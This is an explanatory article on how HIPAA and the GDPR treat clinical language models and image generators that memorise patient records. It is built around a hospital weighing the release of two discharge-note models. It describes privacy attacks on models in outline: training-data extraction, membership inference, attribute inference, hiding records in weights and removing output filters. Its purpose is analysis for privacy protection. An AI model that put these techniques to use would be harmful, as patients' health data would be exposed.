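# Health privacy law and the release of trained clinical models: how HIPAA and the GDPR treat patient data that leaks through model files

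## Trained clinical models, the ways they leak, and the terms of the two laws

Hospitals and researchers train machine learning models on patient records to predict who will fall ill, read scans and draft clinical notes. They often want to share the resulting model files so that other hospitals can use the models or other researchers can check and improve them. A model can retain details of individual records, and people who use it can sometimes extract them, even though the file contains numbers rather than names and diagnoses. The laws that matter most when this happens are the US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Their drafters had records in mind, and neither text mentions trained models.

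Suppose a hospital has built two versions of a model that writes discharge notes, the summaries doctors complete when a patient goes home. It trained both on 200,000 past notes and now wants to publish the model. Before training version A, the hospital removed from the notes the 18 kinds of identifier that HIPAA lists, such as names, street addresses and medical record numbers. It trained version B on the unaltered notes. The two files are the same size, and nobody could tell them apart by looking at the numbers inside.

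### What training leaves in the file

A language model consists mostly of parameters (also called weights), often billions of them. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word fragment), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After many of these adjustments, the parameters encode common patterns in discharge notes, for example, that a hip replacement tends to be followed by a blood thinner and a physiotherapy appointment.

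This training procedure does not separate general patterns across patients from facts about one patient. If a single note contains an odd sentence about a patient's brother, parameters that make that exact sentence more likely also lower the training error, so training will favour them if the model has enough capacity.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the distinction an exact form. They measure memorisation by compression: a model has memorised a text to the extent that a person who has the model can store the text in fewer bits. Part of that saving comes from general knowledge of the language, so they subtract it, using a reference model R that stands for the general pattern of the data. For a record x and a trained model M, what remains is

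mem(x) = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

where H(x | R) is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who has only the reference model, and H(x | R, M) is the length for someone who also has the trained one. For a routine note that reads like thousands of others the difference is close to zero. For a note with an unusual history it can be large, but only if the trained model has retained something of that note.

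To measure how much a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, models memorised until they approached their limit, and as the data grew further, they retained fewer details of single records and learned more reusable patterns. The amount of data per parameter therefore matters a good deal, and clinical models can have far less of it than general-purpose ones. Morris and colleagues mention a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. The closest real parallel to version B is in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, where Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training a model with about 9 billion parameters on 378,035 identified primary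 care notes. Those notes supplied about one token for every nine parameters.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the hospital's 9-billion-parameter model has room for roughly four gigabytes. If the 200,000 discharge notes are as long as those primary care notes, they amount to about two gigabytes of plain text, and text compresses well. The notes could therefore fit in the model file, though this doesn't show that they are in it. The estimate is rough because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and because a hospital usually starts from a model that has already used some of its capacity on general text.

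Language models are more likely to memorise text that recurs in their training data. Doctors often copy passages from an old note into a new one, so the same sentence about a patient can appear many times.

A model file can also contain more than parameters. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, list what software commonly saves: the model's layout, the settings the researcher chose (sometimes with the names of variables in the dataset), and the state of the training process, so that training can be resumed. Some older kinds of model store actual training records. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so it cannot work without their records. A researcher who exports such a model also exports patient data, perhaps without realising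 it.

### Kinds of leakage

Extraction means recovering training records, or parts of them, from a model, and it can happen by accident. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, describe a hypothetical case in which a doctor writing up one patient accepts an automatic suggestion for the follow-up line. A vendor had tuned the model on identified discharge summaries, and the suggestion is a line from another patient's summary, including that patient's name. Ronaghi and colleagues tested deliberate extraction on their own model by simulating someone who knows only what an appointment reminder would show. Of the resulting texts, 96% contained at least one passage that matched the patient's notes word for word.

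Text that matches a training note does not always disclose a patient's information. Much of the matching text in that experiment was boilerplate, such as "negative for chest pain," that appears in thousands of patients' notes. A model can also generate a likely sentence that was not in its training data. Anyone testing for extraction therefore has to compare the output with the training notes, then check whether the matching words are specific to one patient or common to many.

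For scans, extraction means reconstructing images. Some hospitals train image generators so that they can share artificial scans instead of real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained such generators on CT, MRI and X-ray collections. They had each generator produce as many images as it had trained on, without giving it a description of any patient. They then looked for near-copies of real scans, including mirrored and rotated ones, and found copies of more than a third of the training images on average. A stranger can learn little from a scan with no name attached, but someone can learn more if they know that the collection came from a particular hospital's tumour clinic, or if they have another scan of the same person to compare.

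Membership inference addresses a narrower question, whether a given person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions for records they were trained on, and that small difference can reveal that a record was used. The person asking must already have some or all of the record, so what else they learn depends on whose records went into the model. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Someone who has a person's blood test and establishes that it was in the training set learns that the person has cancer. For a model trained on the general population, the same discovery may be harmless. Membership in the hospital's 200,000 notes would reveal that the person had stayed there, which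 is a minor disclosure if it is a general hospital but a serious one if it is a psychiatric clinic.

Someone who knows part of a patient's record may also use the model to infer a missing attribute. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) describes research on models that choose the dose of an anticoagulant whose effect depends on the patient's genes. Using some demographic information about patients in the training data, the researchers could infer those patients' genetic markers.

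This kind of leak is easy to confuse with ordinary prediction. A model may correctly suggest that a heavy smoker has lung disease without having trained on that smoker's record. To separate the two, Ronaghi and colleagues took six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, and for each one compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. When they gave the model only facts such as age, sex and occupation, its output revealed no more about the first group than about the second, so its correct answers came from general inference. When they added the appointment details, the output revealed clearly more about the patients in the training data, and that difference measures what leaked from their records.

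Finally, a dishonest insider can hide data in the file. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*, say that a researcher could embed patients' records in a model's weights and then export them. A model file may run to gigabytes, so it can hold thousands of records that would not fit in a summary table, and nobody can check it by eye. Veale and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the training procedure produced models that leaked large amounts of private data and were nearly indistinguishable from normally trained ones. Good performance is therefore little evidence that a model file contains no hidden patient data.

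Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that an ordinary breach of a hospital's systems is often a simpler way to steal patient data than any of these. A published model differs from a breached database in that the hospital itself released it.

### Release routes

How much of this a recipient can attempt depends on how the model reaches them.

| Route | What the recipient can do | What the hospital can still do |
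|---|---|---|
| Open download | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the file without limit | Withdraw the download page, but not the copies |
| Download under agreement | The same things technically, within signed terms | Choose the recipients and enforce the terms |
| Query access | Send inputs and read outputs | Log, limit, filter or end the access |
| Export from a secure research environment | Whatever the route after export allows | Have the file checked before it leaves |

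A hospital that releases a model for open download cannot, in practice, take it back. Recipients can query the model as often as they like on their own machines, where the hospital cannot monitor them, and they can study its parameters. They can also remove any filter the hospital added to stop the model from printing names. Such filters only block outputs, so the memorised text remains in the parameters.

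An agreement limits who can access the model and exposes those people to consequences if they break its terms, though it adds no technical barrier. Such agreements are already used for sharing records. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's reproduction of official commentary, says that under a "data use agreement" or "restricted access agreement", the recipient accepts limits on who can use or receive the data.

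With query access, the file stays on the hospital's servers. Security researchers call this black-box access, and they call having the file itself white-box access. Query access generally lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The membership test that Knolle and colleagues studied requires only one request for the model's prediction on a single record. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues add that an outsider can, over time, record enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Query access also has a drawback for honest users. As Veale and colleagues observe, the queries may themselves be medical records, and a clinic that doesn't want to send those to another organisation's server has good reason to ask for the file.

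A secure research environment (called a "trusted research environment" or "safe haven" in British sources) is a controlled computing system in which approved researchers analyse patient data that they cannot take away. Staff check each result before it leaves. These checks were developed for tables, graphs and summary statistics, which a trained person can read, and they work poorly for a file of model weights. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues reported on interviews with 20 such environments, 14 of them in the UK, and found that none had mature procedures for releasing models. The risk also depends on where the file goes after export, which may be a single partner hospital or a public code-sharing site.

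### The terms of HIPAA

HIPAA's rules apply to covered entities and their business associates. Under the applicability section in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), covered entities are health plans, healthcare clearinghouses (which process billing data), and healthcare providers that send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. Business associates are contractors that handle patient data for a covered entity. If a hospital pays a company to train a model on its notes, the company would ordinarily be a business associate.

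These organisations must safeguard protected health information, or PHI. University of Oregon's *Protected Health Information* defines it as individually identifiable health information that a covered entity or its business associate transmits or maintains, in any form or medium. The information must concern a person's health, care or payment for care, and it must either identify the person or give a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. Because the definition depends on who holds the information, a discharge note that is PHI in a hospital's archive can fall outside HIPAA when held by a private individual who has downloaded it.

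Health information stops being PHI when it passes one of two de-identification tests. One of them, Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove the 18 listed identifiers. According to OHSU's *Patient identifiers from HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2018), which reprints the rule, the list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation may keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also remove dates tied to the patient, except for the year. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issues the rules, says the organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or in combination with other information, to identify a person.

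Under the Expert Determination test, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information (eCFR). The judgement therefore depends on who will receive the information, whereas Safe Harbor applies the same list to every recipient.

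Version A's training notes were de-identified using the Safe Harbor list, which is difficult with free text. Ronaghi and colleagues note that de-identification of clinical notes is imperfect, and that occupation, family relationships and a long medical history can identify a person even after the explicit identifiers are removed. For example, a note about a trapeze artist whose twin had the same rare tumour might pass every filter in the hospital's software and still identify the patient.

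### The terms of the GDPR

Within its territorial reach, the GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It does not single out healthcare organisations and has no checklist of identifiers. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble, deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means reasonably likely to be used by the holder "or by another person", given the cost, the time and the available technology. As Veale and colleagues explain, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2016 *Breyer* judgment that the information needed to identify someone does not all have to be held by one party.

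Health data is a special category under Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or, under conditions, scientific research. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A contractor that works on the controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. A hospital that decides to train a note-writing model on its patients' records is the controller for that training, even if it hires a company to do the work.

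Pseudonymised data is data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. A typical example is a file of notes with code numbers in place of names, where the key is kept in another department's safe. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for anyone who can use the key. Only anonymous data, which does not relate to an identifiable person, falls outside the GDPR.

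"De-identified" in the American sense does not mean "anonymous" in the European sense, though people in hospitals often use the words interchangeably. A US hospital can treat notes that have passed the Safe Harbor test as outside HIPAA. A hospital in France or Germany with the same stripped notes would still have the original records, and could use them to trace many of the notes back to patients. Version A's training notes would therefore most likely be pseudonymised there, and the GDPR would apply to them in full. Version B's notes are PHI under HIPAA and personal data under the GDPR.

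These classifications concern the notes. For the trained model file, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues distinguish three possibilities under the GDPR. If the model contains only anonymous data, the regulation does not apply. If it contains pseudonymised personal data, whoever handles it needs security measures that match the risk. If the risk of disclosure is high enough, the release calls for a contract that also settles who takes over the original controller's duties once the file has left. In their view, the category depends on an assessment of what the model could disclose, so the hospital cannot determine it just from how it prepared the notes.

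## How HIPAA's secondary-use rules apply to a model file

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs how covered entities and business associates use and disclose PHI. It can therefore apply to a model both when a hospital trains it on patients' notes and when the hospital gives the file to someone else. Permission to train the model does not include permission to share or publish it.

HHS first issued the HIPAA Privacy Rule in December 2000 (Congressional Research Service, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). The rule has no category for something a hospital makes out of protected health information. Dhiman's *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) notes that HIPAA does not directly address model training, so engineering teams have to work out how its general duties apply.

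### Lawful routes to the training data

The permissions are in Part 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR), and six of them matter for training data. Section 164.502(b) limits most uses of PHI to the "minimum necessary", meaning the hospital may use only as much as the purpose reasonably requires.

A hospital can most easily justify training a model on its own patients' PHI as part of its health care operations, for which section 164.506 lets it use PHI without asking the patients. Section 164.501 defines these operations to include quality assessment and improvement, provided that producing generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose of any resulting study. A hospital that trains a note-writing model to reduce its own doctors' typing has a good case that this qualifies, and it can run the model on its own wards.

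A hospital may disclose PHI for another hospital's quality work only if both have had a relationship with the patient and the PHI concerns that relationship. If the model file contains PHI, giving it to a partner hospital would not meet this condition for any patient whose PHI is in the file but whom the partner has never treated. A hospital that planned from the start to publish the model for other researchers would also struggle to justify the project as quality improvement.

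HIPAA would more likely treat that project as research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Researchers can use PHI with each patient's written authorisation under section 164.508. The form must describe the information, the purpose, and the people or class of people who will receive it. In principle, a patient could agree to let anyone download a model that might repeat parts of their notes. Authorisation is the only one of the six routes that could cover the open release of a file known to contain PHI. Getting it from 200,000 past patients is hardly practical, since many will have moved or died. Patients can also revoke an authorisation, except to the extent that the hospital has already relied on it, so revoking it after training may not affect the file.

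Researchers who can't collect authorisations can ask an institutional review board or a privacy board to waive them under section 164.512(i). The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and that it would be impracticable without the waiver or without the PHI. To show minimal risk, the researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers and a plan to destroy them as soon as possible, unless there is a good reason to keep them. They must also give written assurances that they will not reuse the PHI or disclose it to others, with narrow exceptions.

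A team that trains version B under a waiver, promises to destroy the identifiers and then posts a model file containing some of them has broken its promise, even if it deleted every note on schedule. A board can prevent this by asking at the outset what will happen to the model, but section 164.512(i) does not require it to ask.

Section 164.514(e) lets a hospital share patient data with less paperwork. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep details such as admission dates, towns and ZIP codes. It can share the result, called a limited data set, for research, public health or health care operations. A limited data set is still PHI, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement. The agreement limits who can use the data and forbids the recipient to identify patients, contact them or disclose the data in ways the agreement doesn't allow. If a model trained on the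 data can reproduce the records, posting the file would probably violate the limits on disclosure. The hospital and the recipient can settle this by adding a clause about trained models to the agreement, ideally before training.

De-identified data gives the most freedom. Under section 164.502(d), the Privacy Rule no longer applies to data de-identified through Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, so HIPAA doesn't limit training a model on it or selling or publishing that model. The hospital also doesn't need patients' permission to de-identify their data, because de-identification counts as a health care operation. Dhiman calls de-identification the only technique that can take data entirely out of HIPAA's scope, but warns that it is technically demanding for free-text notes and images.

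A hospital can give PHI to a business associate under sections 164.502(e) and 164.504(e). The business associate may generally do with it only what the hospital itself could do and what their contract permits. A company that tunes a model for the hospital on the hospital's notes stays within these limits. If the company wants to keep the model and sell it to others, it needs a contract term that lets it de-identify the notes first, or some other permission.

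When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the PHI it holds, if feasible. A company that deletes the notes but keeps a model that has memorised some of them has arguably not destroyed the PHI. Dhiman recommends that these contracts explicitly cover model training, hosting, logging and evaluation, as well as storage.

### Whether publishing the file discloses PHI

HIPAA defines disclosure broadly in section 160.103, to include releasing, transferring or giving access to information outside the organisation that holds it. Posting a model file is plainly a release, so the open question is whether the file contains PHI.

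PHI includes information in any form or medium, so a model file is not exempt merely because it consists of numbers. A hospital that posted a compressed archive of its notes would be disclosing them, even though the archive is unreadable without the right software. Model weights are harder to assess because nobody can list what they contain.

The hospital trained version B on unaltered notes. If a tester gives it a patient's name and admission date, and it completes the note with her actual diagnosis, one too rare to guess from general knowledge, then the file contains health information tied to an identified person. Posting the file would disclose PHI, and authorisation is the only route above that could permit public disclosure.

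If the tester finds nothing, the file's status is less clear, because methods the tester didn't try might still extract patient data. The Privacy Rule doesn't presume that a model trained on PHI is itself PHI, and it doesn't exempt models either. The hospital can probably best resolve the doubt by having an expert apply the Expert Determination test to the file itself and document whether the risk of identification is "very small".

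Safe Harbor is not a realistic option for version B's file, because the hospital would have to remove names and record numbers from weights that nobody can read.

Keeping the model file on the hospital's own server does not avoid disclosure if outsiders can open the file there, because giving them access to PHI also counts as disclosure. With query access, outsiders receive only the model's outputs, so the hospital discloses PHI when an output contains it. The hospital can at least check its logs to see whether that has happened.

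Memorisation is the main worry for version B, but it is not in itself a HIPAA problem for version A if version A's training notes met the Safe Harbor conditions. Such notes were no longer PHI when training began, and merely memorising them doesn't make them PHI again. Even if someone extracted a whole stripped note, HIPAA would treat this as a release of de-identified data, which the hospital could have posted directly.

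This argument depends on whether the notes met the conditions. Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove every listed identifier. Suppose each note contains ten names, telephone numbers or other listed identifiers, and the hospital's software finds 99% of them. Across 200,000 notes, it would miss 20,000 of them. The notes with missed identifiers would not be de-identified under Safe Harbor, so the hospital would have trained on PHI without realising it.

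The training might still have been lawful as health care operations, but version A's file would then need the same examination as version B's. The model may also memorise the missed identifiers, especially if the software missed the same surname in several copied passages.

### "Actual knowledge" and failed leakage tests

Safe Harbor requires the hospital both to remove the 18 identifiers and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. In its 2012 guidance on de-identification methods, HHS defined actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, such as when a hospital has itself concluded that the information could identify someone.

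The guidance gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Occupation isn't one of the 18 listed identifiers, but a hospital that notices this entry knows that many people could work out who the patient is. Other examples are a record of a rare clinical event that the press has covered, and a release to someone who the hospital knows has a relative in the data or a means of identifying the records.

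According to HHS, knowing that re-identification studies and methods exist does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge, because the hospital need not assume that every recipient has the skills to use them. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to remain a simple test. Reading about Ronaghi and colleagues' extraction experiment therefore does not by itself give a privacy officer actual knowledge about the hospital's own notes.

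A failed leakage test on the hospital's own model is different because it concerns the hospital's own data. The guidance doesn't address such tests, and their legal effect probably depends on the results.

- **A missed identifier.** Version A prints a patient's real telephone number. The notes failed Safe Harbor's removal requirement, so the question of actual knowledge does not arise.
- **A stripped note that points to one person.** Version A reproduces the note about the trapeze artist whose twin had the same rare tumour, and the tester realises who it is. This closely resembles the HHS example of the university president, and the hospital now has actual knowledge about that note.
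- **Matching text that identifies nobody.** Version A reproduces a stripped passage about a routine hip replacement. The hospital has learned that the model memorises, but not that anyone could identify the patient.
- **Successful membership inference.** A tester who already has a patient's stripped note establishes that it was in the training set. Whether this counts is debatable. The tester has learned something about the note, but may still not know whose it is.

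Testers at the hospital can also compare outputs with the original records, which outsiders can't do. A match that testers can find only by using those records is weak evidence that an outsider could identify anyone.

Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition gives hospitals a reason not to test their models for leakage. The rule does not require such a test, and a hospital that never runs one is less likely to learn something that would disqualify its data. A hospital that tests its model can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that releases the same model untested. Expert Determination avoids much of this problem because the expert has to analyse the risk before reaching a conclusion.

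### The January 2025 statement from HHS

HHS came closest to addressing trained models directly in January 2025, when it proposed changes to HIPAA's Security Rule, which sets safeguards for electronic PHI (ePHI). A federal advisory committee on health statistics had recommended that HHS clarify how HIPAA applies to AI. HHS agreed, and wrote in the proposal that "ePHI in AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" is protected when a regulated entity (a covered entity or business associate) maintains it for covered functions (90 FR 898, 990).

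The wording assumes that a prediction model can contain ePHI. A model trained on ePHI doesn't necessarily contain any, so someone still has to check each file. HHS noted that generative AI tools have output names and personal information from their training data, and it warned that training models on patient data could lead to impermissible disclosures. These statements support treating version B as a file that may contain PHI. They add little for version A if its notes were properly de-identified, because those notes contained no ePHI.

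The phrase "for covered functions" may also limit the statement. Covered functions are the activities that make an organisation a healthcare provider, health plan or clearinghouse. A model that a university keeps purely for research might fall outside them.

The statement is not binding law. It appears in the proposal's preamble, in a section that asks the public for information about new technologies, so it would not become part of the Code of Federal Regulations even if HHS adopted the proposed text. But HHS presented it as a description of existing law, so a hospital should expect HHS investigators to take this view already.

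A court would not have to agree with them. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading meets several other conditions, including that it represents the agency's official position. A passing statement in a request for information might not qualify.

The practical duties that HHS described concern security inside the organisation and do not set a test for releasing a model. Regulated entities already have to analyse risks to their ePHI, and HHS expects this analysis to cover how much ePHI an AI tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output. The proposal would also require a written inventory of technology assets, which HHS would expect to include AI software that an organisation has trained on ePHI. Version B would be in that inventory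 even if nobody had shown that it leaks.

### *Dinerstein v. Google* and payment in models

A hospital may prefer to let a technology company train the model in return for free use of it. Disclosing the patient data for this purpose may breach HIPAA before any model exists, because section 164.502(a)(5)(ii) bars covered entities and business associates from selling PHI without the patients' authorisation. A sale includes a disclosure for which the organisation is paid, directly or indirectly, by the recipient. HHS explained when it adopted the provision in 2013 that payment in kind counts. Research has an exception, but only if the sole payment is a reasonable fee that covers the cost of preparing and sending the data.

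Matt Dinerstein, a former patient of the University of Chicago Medical Center, challenged such an arrangement in *Dinerstein v. Google*. The university had given Google several years of patient records for research on predicting medical events. In return, it received a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research. The university had removed names and other direct identifiers from the records but left in dates of service and free-text notes. Dates of service are on the Safe Harbor list, so the records did not meet that standard.

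HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on state law, including a claim that the hospital had broken its promises about the privacy of his records. A federal district court in Illinois dismissed the case in 2020. The court accepted, at that early stage, his argument that a licence to use trained models could be payment for the records, but it rejected the contract claim because he had not adequately alleged the economic loss that Illinois law requires.

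Dinerstein appealed, and in 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled against him for a different reason. It held that he had not plausibly alleged that Google had identified him or was likely to, so he had no concrete injury and the federal courts had no power to hear his case. The court therefore did not decide whether the licence made the transfer a sale.

The district court's view does not bind other courts, but it gives hospitals reason to be careful. If the hospital in the example gave a company its unaltered notes and took free use of version B as payment, handing over the notes could be an unlawful sale, whether or not the model later leaked. Notes that had met Safe Harbor would not carry this risk, because they would no longer be PHI.

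If version B contains PHI, a hospital that sells the finished file is selling PHI. Offering the file free to everyone would avoid the sale rule, but the hospital would still need permission for the disclosure.

### Where HIPAA stops

Suppose the hospital posts version B, and a student downloads it and extracts a patient's note. The hospital may have violated the Privacy Rule, but the student generally has not, because the student is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The student could repost the note, and a software company could build a product on the file, without either taking on a HIPAA duty. Authorisation forms must warn patients that a recipient may pass the information on and that the Privacy Rule may then no longer protect it.

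A university that operates a hospital can choose to be a "hybrid entity", which means HIPAA applies to the hospital but not, for example, to the computer science department. Sending the model file from the hospital to the department is then a disclosure, even though the file never leaves campus.

Unlike the student, a second hospital that downloads version B is a covered entity, so identifiable health information that it receives and keeps is ordinarily PHI. The hospital could therefore become responsible for fragments of notes about people it has never treated, perhaps without knowing that the file contains them.

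Recipients outside HIPAA may still have duties under a data use agreement, state privacy law or the consumer protection rules that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The first hospital also keeps its duties, including any duty to notify patients of a breach. But HIPAA gives it no power to stop a stranger from using the file, so patients' protection depends mostly on the decision whether to release it.

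### New and pending rules

HHS published a final rule amending the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 and aims to improve care coordination and patients' access to their own information, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by the US Government Accountability Office. Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) reports that organisations then have 180 days to comply and that the deadline for giving patients their records falls from 30 days to 15. Neither account mentions a change to the de-identification tests or a provision on AI, although a short summary could leave out a minor one.

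The proposed Security Rule changes are further off. HHS has moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial proposals, but such forecasts are unreliable. It also read the department's agenda as a sign that HHS would leave the 15-day deadline out of its Privacy Rule changes, and HHS included it. Courts can also overturn a finished rule. In June 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down most of HHS's 2024 privacy rule on reproductive healthcare, according to the department's *Regulatory Initiatives*.

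A bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (S. 3097), explicitly mentions AI training data. As introduced by Senator Bill Cassidy, it would give HHS a year to publish guidance on how the minimum necessary standard applies to data used for AI. An amended version (U.S. Senate, 2026) came out of committee on 4 August 2026.

Accounts of the amended section conflict. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by the health data company Sahha, quotes the section as requiring binding regulations, instead of guidance, on information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. But an undated summary by the Senate HELP Committee, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, still describes the section as requiring guidance. The bill is not law on either account.

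A minimum necessary rule would mainly affect what goes into training. It might lead the hospital to leave patients' names out of version B's training notes if the model doesn't need them to learn to write a discharge note. That would reduce what the file could leak, but the rule would not determine whether the hospital could publish the file.

Section 8 of the bill as introduced could affect release more directly. It would require HHS to set national standards for de-identified information, including standards for using privacy-enhancing technologies to create it. Under those standards, information passed to someone else would count as de-identified only if the recipient agreed in writing not to re-identify anyone and to impose the same condition on later recipients. The committee's summary mentions the national standards but not this condition.

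If Congress enacted the condition, it could affect even version A. At present, a hospital can post properly de-identified notes on a public website without a contract. Under the condition, the hospital could not assume that notes stripped of identifiers would still count as de-identified when a stranger extracted them from an openly downloadable model. It might have to get a signed agreement from everyone who wanted the model file.

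## How the GDPR applies to a model file

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using, sharing and deleting it. The law treats training a clinical model, releasing its file and running it as separate acts.

| Act | When the GDPR applies | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Training on patients' notes | Whenever the notes are personal data, even if the model retains none of it | The hospital |
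| Releasing the file | If the file contains personal data | The hospital |
| Running the model | If the file contains personal data, or if the user enters a patient's details | Whoever decides to run it, and for what purpose |

A hospital may have a legal basis for training a model but none for publishing it. If the model retains no information about any patient, the hospital can release it without regard to the GDPR, even though the GDPR applied in full to the training. The GDPR still applies when a clinic enters a current patient's record into such a model, because the clinic is processing that patient's data.

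The main guidance on trained models comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities issue joint opinions. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises authorities to distinguish the stages of a model's life, because each stage may have its own purpose and controller. It also advises them to ask early whether the developer intends to keep the model in-house or pass it to others. A hospital that plans to publish its model should therefore say so before training begins.

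### Legal grounds for training

To train a model on patients' notes, a hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would to process any personal data. It also needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data.

Public hospitals will usually rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers public-interest tasks laid down in EU or national law. A private hospital can use it too if the law covers its activities. Otherwise, it may rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which requires it to weigh the project's benefits against patients' interests and rights. Public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks. Consent is a third option, but collecting it from 200,000 past patients is as impractical as collecting HIPAA authorisations.

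Under Article 9, the hospital could seek explicit consent, but it would face the same practical difficulty. It could also consider Article 9(2)(h), which covers providing care and managing health services. That exception might cover a note-writing model for the hospital's own doctors, much as HIPAA's category of health care operations does. It is a poor fit for a model built for outside researchers, because the hospital doesn't need such a model to treat its patients or run its wards.

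The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) applies only if EU or national law permits the research, and that law must be proportionate and include specific measures to protect patients. In Germany, Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers process health data without consent if the research requires it and their interests substantially outweigh the patient's. They may publish personal data only if the patient consents or publication is indispensable for presenting research on contemporary events. A German hospital that relied on Section 27 might therefore be able to train version B but not publish it, if the file contains personal data.

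Article 9(4) also lets countries add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. Hospitals in two countries that train a model together may have to satisfy two sets of rules.

The hospital must also justify using notes written for patient care to train software. Article 5(1)(b) bars reuse that is incompatible with the original purpose, but scientific research is presumed compatible if the researchers follow Article 89. For most other reuse without consent, the hospital must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), whose factors include how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect patients.

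Article 89(1) requires researchers to protect patients' rights, in particular by using no more data than the research needs. They must use data that doesn't identify anyone if they can achieve their aim with it.

### What the draft research guidelines add

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* interpret these provisions in detail. The EDPB adopted them as a draft on 15 April 2026 and took comments until 25 June. They aren't final, but they show how the authorities that enforce the GDPR currently read it.

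The draft first lists six factors for deciding what counts as scientific research: a methodical approach, adherence to ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, an aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six is presumed to qualify. If it misses some, the controller has to explain why it is still research. Commercial motives don't disqualify a project. One of the EDPB's examples is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university, submits the project to ethical review and publishes the results.

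If the hospital trains versions A and B to study how removing identifiers affects a note-writing model, and publishes its findings, the project would probably count as research. Tuning a vendor's product to speed up one ward's paperwork probably wouldn't, in which case the presumption of compatibility would not apply.

Open results are one of the six factors, but this does not necessarily favour publishing the model, because the EDPB also says that publication must respect people's privacy. It says that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only with consent or in certain fields, such as research on politicians. A hospital could publish its methods, code and test results without publishing the weights. In a factsheet on the draft, the EDPB (2026) says that researchers' duties continue through the dissemination of results.

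Under the draft, a compatible purpose is not enough to make the reuse of health data lawful. The hospital can often keep the Article 6 basis on which it first collected the data, unless that basis was consent or a legal obligation. It must also check whether the Article 9 exception it originally relied on suits the research. An exception for treating patients may not, so the hospital may need to rely on national research legislation or explicit consent.

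Moerel disputes this reading in a submission to the consultation, calling it unnecessarily strict and inconsistent with the GDPR. She points to Recital 50, under which compatible reuse requires no separate legal basis, and argues that the presumption of compatibility covers health data too. If she is right, a hospital could train a research model on its notes without finding a new Article 9 exception, subject to any extra national rules on health data.

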